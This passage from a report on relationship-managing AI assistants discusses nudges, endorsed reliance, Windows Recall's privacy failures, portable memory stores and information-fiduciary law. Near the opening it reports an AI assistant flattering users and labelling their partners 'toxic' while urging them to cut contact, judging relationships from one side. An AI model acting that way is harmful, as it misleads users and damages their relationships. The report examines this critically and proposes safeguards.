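These findings don't show how prompts affect people. Most of the users had asked for a script or a verdict, whereas Vellum's assistant prompts people without being asked. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone became more dependent over months. An always-on assistant could have more influence because it chooses when to prompt, or less because a one-line reminder is much easier to ignore than a long conversation.

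Randomised trials can give stronger evidence of cause and effect. Sharma and colleagues cite two, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which found no clear long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after talking to an AI that flattered them.

So an assistant can push people apart as well as together. In some of the conversations with Claude, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. A man who had quarrelled with his mother might get a prompt at lunch to call her, then complain about her to the same assistant that evening and be told he was right to stay away. Both times, the assistant would be judging a relationship it knew mostly from his side.

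### Reliance that people would endorse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, accepts forms of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so it is fine for Claude to write it for them. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about them having other support too.

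Under the constitution, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid being paternalistic. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show whether it made a difference.

Whether users would endorse the help after thinking it over is a better standard than whether they like the assistant at the time. Most people would probably be happy relying on an assistant for birthdays, even on reflection. Fewer would be happy to learn that an assistant had written every message they had sent their mother for a year. Someone who wants to get better at keeping in touch might endorse prompts that become less specific over time. The assistant could suggest calling a particular friend in the first month, and later just ask whether the user would like to talk to anyone that week.

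However, the assistant has to guess what the user would endorse. It might conclude that the estranged daughter would, on reflection, want to make peace with her father, perhaps because many people in its training data regretted not doing so. It would then be relying again on an idea of what a good daughter does, and attributing that idea to her. It would be safer to ask people what help they want, at a calm moment and without suggesting an answer. Sharma and colleagues similarly propose that assistants check in with users from time to time.

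### Keeping the decision with the user

Better-designed prompts would avoid many of these problems. Vellum's could read: "In March, you asked me to tell you if two weeks went by without a call to your mother. It's been 15 days, counting only phone calls." The user can then see which rule produced the prompt and what the count leaves out. If they saw her on Sunday, they can dismiss the prompt without wondering whether they have neglected her.

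Explaining a nudge may not make it much less effective, although companies may worry that it will. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default choice worked just as well after people learned that someone had chosen it because it is usually effective. That is a very different decision from whether to call someone, so the study is only suggestive. A full explanation would also cover the timing, as in "I'm asking on Sunday evening because you usually call then."

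An explanation doesn't solve the problem of the hypernudge if the assistant keeps looking for the wording that is hardest to resist. A company could prevent this by not measuring success by the number of calls people make after a prompt. Otherwise, an assistant that made people feel guilty would look like an improvement.

Letting users write the rules avoids most false assumptions about their families. A user might write "my sister, monthly, but not in exam season", which the assistant couldn't infer from call history. However, people who are too busy to call may also be too busy to write rules. The assistant could ask new users once whether they want reminders about anyone. It shouldn't suggest names from the call history, because the first might be a father the user has chosen not to call.

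Users also need an easy way to stop prompts about someone permanently. The daughter should be able to turn off all prompts about her father with one tap, without explaining why. Her choice should also cover his birthday, old photos of him and gift ideas for Father's Day, and it should stay in effect after software updates. The assistant has to remember who he is to do this, but it doesn't need to store what he did.

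When users say no to reminders, the assistant may still have to give some if someone else's safety is at stake. If the host tires of hearing about Anna's allergy, the assistant can stop the routine reminders, but it should still warn the host if satay goes on the menu.

Prompts should also expire. A suggestion to call on Sunday could disappear on Sunday night and not return on Monday as a prompt that says "13 days". Horvitz's LookOut similarly withdrew a question that the user had ignored. If the user ignores two prompts about the same person, the assistant could stop mentioning that person until the user does. Someone whose mother has died would then get at most two prompts to call her, which would limit the harm.

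Two prompts may not be enough for someone who forgets easily. They could ask for more, and the extra prompts wouldn't be paternalistic because they had asked for them. The rules also need an expiry date, since a rule from March may no longer suit the user by December. After a year, the assistant could ask once whether to keep a rule, and drop it if the user doesn't answer.

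## Windows Recall and portable memory: who should hold the record

A rule such as "never mention my father" is sensitive in itself, and an assistant has to keep it somewhere. Anyone who can unlock the user's laptop may find a rule stored there, and a company may be able to read one stored on its servers. Some people want such records to stay on the user's device. Others propose a store that the user carries from one service to another, or having the records held by a company with a legal duty to be loyal to the user.

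### Microsoft's record of the screen

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a "photographic memory" for Windows. It saves a screenshot to the PC every few seconds and makes the text in it searchable. A host who had promised someone a book but forgotten whom could search for the book and find the message from March. Recall doesn't issue reminders, so the host would have to remember making a promise.

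Microsoft's main answer to privacy worries was that Recall's snapshots never left the PC. It told Meyer (2024, *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*) that an attacker would have to get the computer, unlock it and sign in. But Recall would save snapshots unless the user changed the settings, and it wouldn't hide passwords or account numbers in them. Within two days of Recall's announcement, the British and Irish data protection regulators were asking Microsoft questions.

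Attackers didn't need physical access to the computer, because the first version of Recall kept its database as unencrypted text. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont infected a test PC with ordinary data-stealing malware. Beaumont, quoted in Willison (2024), says Microsoft's own security software detected the malware but took over ten minutes to deal with it, and by then his Recall data was "long gone".

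Microsoft promised better protection and then, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, restricted Recall to volunteer testers. In September 2024, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) described a redesign:

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it from Windows.
- The PC encrypts the snapshots and protects the keys with a security chip.
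- Users sign in with their face or fingerprint to search. After setup, a PIN also works, in case the sensor breaks.
- A filter tries to keep out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, and users can exclude apps and websites.

Microsoft released this version in April 2025 on Copilot+ PCs, a line of computers with chips for running AI.

### Who can still open it

The redesign protects the snapshots well against Microsoft and against a thief with a stolen laptop, but much less against someone who can sign in, such as a partner who might guess the PIN by trying birthdays and anniversaries. When Beaumont asked his partner to try to get into Recall on his PC, she guessed his PIN within minutes and found his Signal conversations, including messages he had deleted.

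In 2024, Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that Recall would "be a gift for domestic abusers", as Duo reported, because people in abusive relationships often live with their abuser. Even without Recall, an abuser who knows the PIN can read any message still on the PC. Recall also shows the abuser what the victim deleted, and makes all of it searchable for words like "lawyer" or "shelter". The victim can delete Recall's snapshots too, but has to remember to do it every time, and an abuser may notice the gap.

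Parents can do the same to teenagers whose PINs they know. Some parents have good reasons to check on a child, but a searchable record of everything on the child's screen goes far beyond asking who is coming to a party. It would also show parents what the child's friends wrote about their own families.

Malware is also still a problem. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports that in 2026 the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that malware on a PC could reach Recall's data once the user had signed in. Microsoft replied that this was consistent with its intended protections and classed it as "not a vulnerability". Microsoft's position is defensible, since malware running under a user's account can usually read whatever the user can. But Recall's data can show what someone has been reading and writing for months, and few people have any other file that does.

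The filter helps only partly. TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords* reports that the filter still missed some card numbers and passwords. Even a perfect filter for card numbers would not catch a message about a bereavement, which has no string of digits to detect.

### The friend's side of the conversation

Snapshots also capture whatever other people send. Beaumont sent someone a self-deleting message containing an unpublished photo of a famous friend. Landymore reports in *Microsoft’s AI Secretly Copying All Your Private Messages* that Recall saved the photo and indexed it under the friend's name. Recall would have done the same on the recipient's PC if it had been turned on there.

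In Nissenbaum's terms, the message was sent under the transmission principle that it would disappear. Recall broke that principle even though nothing left the computer. Contextual integrity therefore gives a reason to object to local storage, a reason that checking only who can access the data would miss.

Beaumont advises people to ask whether the other person has Recall on before discussing anything sensitive, which is hard to do in a group. If 1% of people read their chats on a PC that saves snapshots, the chance that at least one of 30 other members does is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how a feature that few people use can affect many more.

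Some app makers now protect their users from Recall by default. In May 2025, Signal began marking its Windows 11 app with the copyright flag that stops people from taking screenshots of films. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Microsoft had given app developers no finer control. The flag blocks all screenshots and can interfere with screen readers for people with impaired vision, so Signal lets users turn it off. The web browser Brave could block Recall more precisely because Microsoft already exempts private browsing. Brave tells Windows that every tab is private (Sahib, *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default*). The ad blocker AdGuard also blocks Recall (Engadget, *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*).

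Signal's setting protects messages only on the computer where it is turned on. If the bereaved guest leaves it on but the host turns it off, the host's PC can save everything she writes to the host. Signal wants operating systems to let apps block all access by AI systems, which would protect her whatever the host chose.

### Recall's state in 2026 and two newer designs

GeekWire (2026) reported in April that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, and Microsoft's help page, *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, still calls it a preview. In January, Windows Central reported that Microsoft was rethinking Recall. Windows Central's sources said the company internally viewed the current version as a failure, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft is reportedly 'pulling back' on stuffing Windows 11 with AI*. By September, Microsoft was also phasing out the Copilot+ brand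 (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*).

In August 2026 OpenAI brought a similar feature to the Mac, Computer History, which lets ChatGPT learn from what people do on their computers. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* explains that it is off by default and records clicks, typing and switches between apps, not pictures of the screen. It should therefore capture less of what friends write, though it can still record what the user types about them. TweakTown reports that the Mac deletes the raw events after 48 hours, but that the memories made from them are unencrypted text files, which other apps in the same user account may be able to read. Recall had stopped using unencrypted storage two years earlier.

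Microsoft has tested an app called Context Vault, which saves only what users choose to put in it, such as a file, a web page or a copied message. Huculak (2026) notes in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that people have to remember to save anything they may want later. This is a drawback for forgetful people, but it keeps out the hundreds of messages that nobody needs. The app could also let other companies' assistants, including Claude, read the saved material. Microsoft hasn't announced the app or said whether it will release it.

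### What Privacy International wants from assistants

The campaign group Privacy International uses Recall as a case study in *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*. It wants assistants to process data on the device where possible, collect little by default and have "minimal and momentary" access, with no accept-all button. It also wants users to be able to control what an assistant infers as well as what they tell it, approve risky steps such as sharing data, and see detailed logs. The group wants outsiders to audit whether these controls work.

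Most of these demands concern the company, but the group's demand that assistants be "paranoid" about who is asking also helps protect users from people nearby. An assistant could, for example, require a new fingerprint scan before it gathered every message to or from one person. This would stop a partner who had picked up an unlocked laptop, but not one who could force the user to scan a finger.

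Momentary access is harder to reconcile with an always-on assistant. It is enough for planning Saturday's menu, since the assistant can read six replies and then lose access, but not for noticing that the neighbour no longer needs a lift. A user who wants the assistant to notice such changes has to give it continuous access to some messages, but that could be limited to one neighbour's messages rather than the whole mailbox.

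Privacy International also points out that a company that makes both the operating system and the assistant may be tempted to remove the permission requests that slow down its own product. In November, when its own assistant wasn't yet a serious rival, Apple limited what agents such as Muse could use on its devices. It may be less inclined to set strict limits once they apply to Siri.

### A store the user carries between services

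A record on one laptop is of little use to a host who is standing in a shop with a phone. In March 2026, a workshop organised by Stanford, the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division proposed a Human Context Protocol, a set of common rules for a memory that belongs to the user and works with any assistant. It is a design, not a product. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes the parts, which would handle the dinner roughly like this:

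1. With the host's permission, the system records a possible memory, such as "Anna can't eat peanuts", together with its date, its source, a category and how certain it is.
2. Software merges duplicates, links entries about the same person and deals with contradictions. It keeps what the host said separate from what a model inferred, and the host can see and correct both.
3. A menu-planning app asks for the guests' diets. It presents a digital token showing that the host has let it read that category.
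4. An authorisation service checks the token. A "context router" then picks the few entries the task needs and removes unrelated details, so the app might receive "no peanuts, no pork, no wine" without any names.
5. A log that nobody can rewrite records which app read what, and when.
6. The app loses access when a temporary permission runs out or the host withdraws it.

This would solve several problems that ChatGPT's users have now. They could tell a stated fact from a guess and change assistants without starting again. The fourth step resembles the filters that keep private facts away from a model, so it could also withhold something the model needs.

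Withdrawing permission blocks the menu app's future requests, but the app keeps whatever it has already received. Stanford HAI says the system shouldn't depend on apps' voluntary good behaviour, but it leaves open the question of how a withdrawal should spread across connected services. A contract or a law could require the app to delete its copy, but the protocol can't delete that copy itself.

Earlier versions of this idea, such as personal online data stores, mostly failed to catch on. Users had to run the store themselves and keep adding to it, and few services supported it. Language models make it easier to add data because people can just talk. But most current memory systems send personal details to an outside company's model to be summarised and sorted, so a store that belongs to the user may still depend on a company that can read it. Stanford HAI would prefer that small models on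 the user's device do this work. It also acknowledges that the largest platforms have little incentive to agree on a standard that helps their customers leave.

For someone with a controlling partner, a single store could be worse than five scattered ones. Anyone who gets into it finds everything in one place, and its access log might show that a legal advice service read the record last Tuesday.

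Friends are no better protected under the proposed standard, which would cover relationships as a type of data but sets no rules for what the people in those relationships may see or refuse. In the workshop's examples, a pupil's maths record and a child's vaccinations, consent comes from the person concerned or a parent. In the dinner case, though, the host would be permitting apps to read about Anna's health.

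### Moving memories by copy and paste

Companies offer much cruder tools today. Google added a memory import to Gemini in March 2026. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about them. They then paste the result into Gemini. Anthropic's Claude has a similar import and can also write out its memories for use elsewhere.

In Google's demonstration, the pasted text is a "User Onboarding Memory Log", described in the log itself as "a durable synthesis" of the person's stored memories. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that nobody wrote this synthesis. The old assistant assembled it from passing remarks, so it reflects "what a system decided you meant" more than what the person said.

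The move can lose a lot of information. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT left out most of what it had stored when asked what it remembered. An import prompt is longer and more specific, so it probably does better, but it relies on the same kind of self-report. The summary may also leave out dates and sources. "Probably vegetarian, based on five requests for recipes" can easily become "vegetarian", and Gemini doesn't have the old chats to check it against.

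The move also exposes more personal information than it needs to. The old company keeps its copy until the user deletes it, which takes several steps in ChatGPT, so two companies hold the record for a while. If the log includes a friend's father's death or Anna's allergy, the second company learns this too. An import tool could easily reduce this exposure by listing the other people in the log and leaving them out unless the user ticks their names.

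European law lets people take their data with them, but only the data they provided, not conclusions a company drew from it. Using this right also mustn't harm the rights of others. Under regulators' guidance, for example, when a person moves their contacts to a new email provider, the provider may store the contacts for that person but may not use them for its own marketing. By the same reasoning, a company that imports a host's memories shouldn't use Anna's allergy to decide which advertisements she sees.

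### A company with a duty of loyalty

Most people will probably keep using whichever company's assistant works best rather than manage the record themselves. The law could then focus on how the company behaves. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, have a legal duty to act in another person's interests. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should have similar duties.

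Balkin argues that people depend on large online companies much as they depend on lawyers and doctors. In both cases, people have to share sensitive information, can't easily check what happens to it, and rely on those who receive it because they present themselves as trustworthy. He would therefore give the companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's. They could still make money from data, but they couldn't invite people's trust and then use the data against them.

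The argument fits assistants better than it fits the search engines and social networks Balkin had in mind, because Zuckerberg has promised an agent that works "on your behalf", while a search engine shows results to a stranger.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users when profits come from advertising. A doctor who earned most of their income by helping others sell things to patients would be a poor fiduciary. They also feared that a vague duty would make the companies look respectable and draw attention away from stronger remedies, such as breaking up the companies or banning some ways of making money.

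Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statute that created duties to users would take priority. That answers the legal objection, but a company would still have a strong commercial incentive to do the least that a court would accept as loyal, and users would rarely be able to prove that it had done less. Several versions of a US bill called the Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, would have created duties to users, but none introduced up to 2023 passed.

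The duty of loyalty can be more definite for assistants that buy things than it was for social networks. Under American agency law, a person who buys on another's behalf may not secretly take a commission from the seller. A program can't owe legal duties, but legislators or courts could apply the same rule to the company that runs it. Meta would then have to tell the host about any commission it earned on a bouquet that Muse suggested, and get the host's agreement. This rule would be far easier to enforce than a general instruction to be loyal.

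Several current proposals go in this direction. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab run Loyal Agents, a project on agents that put the consumer's interests first. Participants in the Stanford workshop wanted conversations with AI to have something close to the privilege that protects what clients tell their lawyers. That would have changed the result in the fraud case where a court could read the defendant's documents with Claude. The legal scholar Noam Kolt is more doubtful. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he argues that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal, such as pay, supervision and penalties, may work badly for software that acts very fast and for reasons that are hard to inspect.

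A duty of loyalty to the user can also harm other people. A lawyer keeps a client's secrets even when other people would benefit from hearing them. An assistant loyal only to its user might help a jealous husband work out from a shared calendar where his wife had been. Lawyers may not help clients commit crimes, and an assistant's duty would need at least that limit, but much controlling behaviour isn't a crime.

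### Comparing the three

The table is based on a reasonably good version of each option: a redesigned Recall that can also give reminders, a working Human Context Protocol, and a company under an enforceable duty.

| | On the user's device | In a portable store | With a loyal company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy from the company | Strong, if the models also run on the device | Good for facts that no app has asked for; weaker if a company runs the store | Depends on the law and its enforcement |
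| Privacy from people close by | Weak if they know the PIN or share the device | Weak if they get into the store, because everything is there | Weak if they know the password, though the company can warn of new sign-ins |
| Quality of help | Limited by smaller models, and by a laptop that is closed or at home | Potentially high, if the router picks the right facts | High, because the assistant can use everything |
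| Ease of leaving | Nothing to retrieve from a company, but encryption ties the data to one device | Easy, if services adopt the standard | Depends on whether the duty includes handing over a usable copy |
| Protection of friends | Their messages stay on the device, but they don't know about the record | Apps may get fewer details, but only the user can refuse | None, unless the duty extends to them |

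The best choice depends on whom the user has most reason to fear. Someone who distrusts Meta but lives alone does well with a record kept on their own device. A person whose partner monitors them may be safer with no record at all, because strong security does little against someone who can demand the password. For them, being able to turn the assistant off easily and without leaving a trace matters more than where the data is stored.

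The options can also be combined. The host's short list for the week fits on a phone, which could give a cloud assistant the three dietary rules for one evening. A duty of loyalty could stop the company from using those rules for anything else. If the promised confidential version of Muse works, a company could run the assistant without being able to read the list. Combining the options helps less with tasks that require searching the whole mailbox.

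Friends do badly in every column, mainly because all three designs treat the record as the user's property. If the company owed a duty of confidentiality to everyone in the record, it couldn't sell information about Anna's peanut allergy or use it for advertising, whoever had typed it in, but the host could still use it to cook for her. The company wouldn't have to find Anna or ask for her consent, which is the main practical obstacle to giving her rights of her own. The duty wouldn't protect her from the host, but she chose to tell the host about her allergy.
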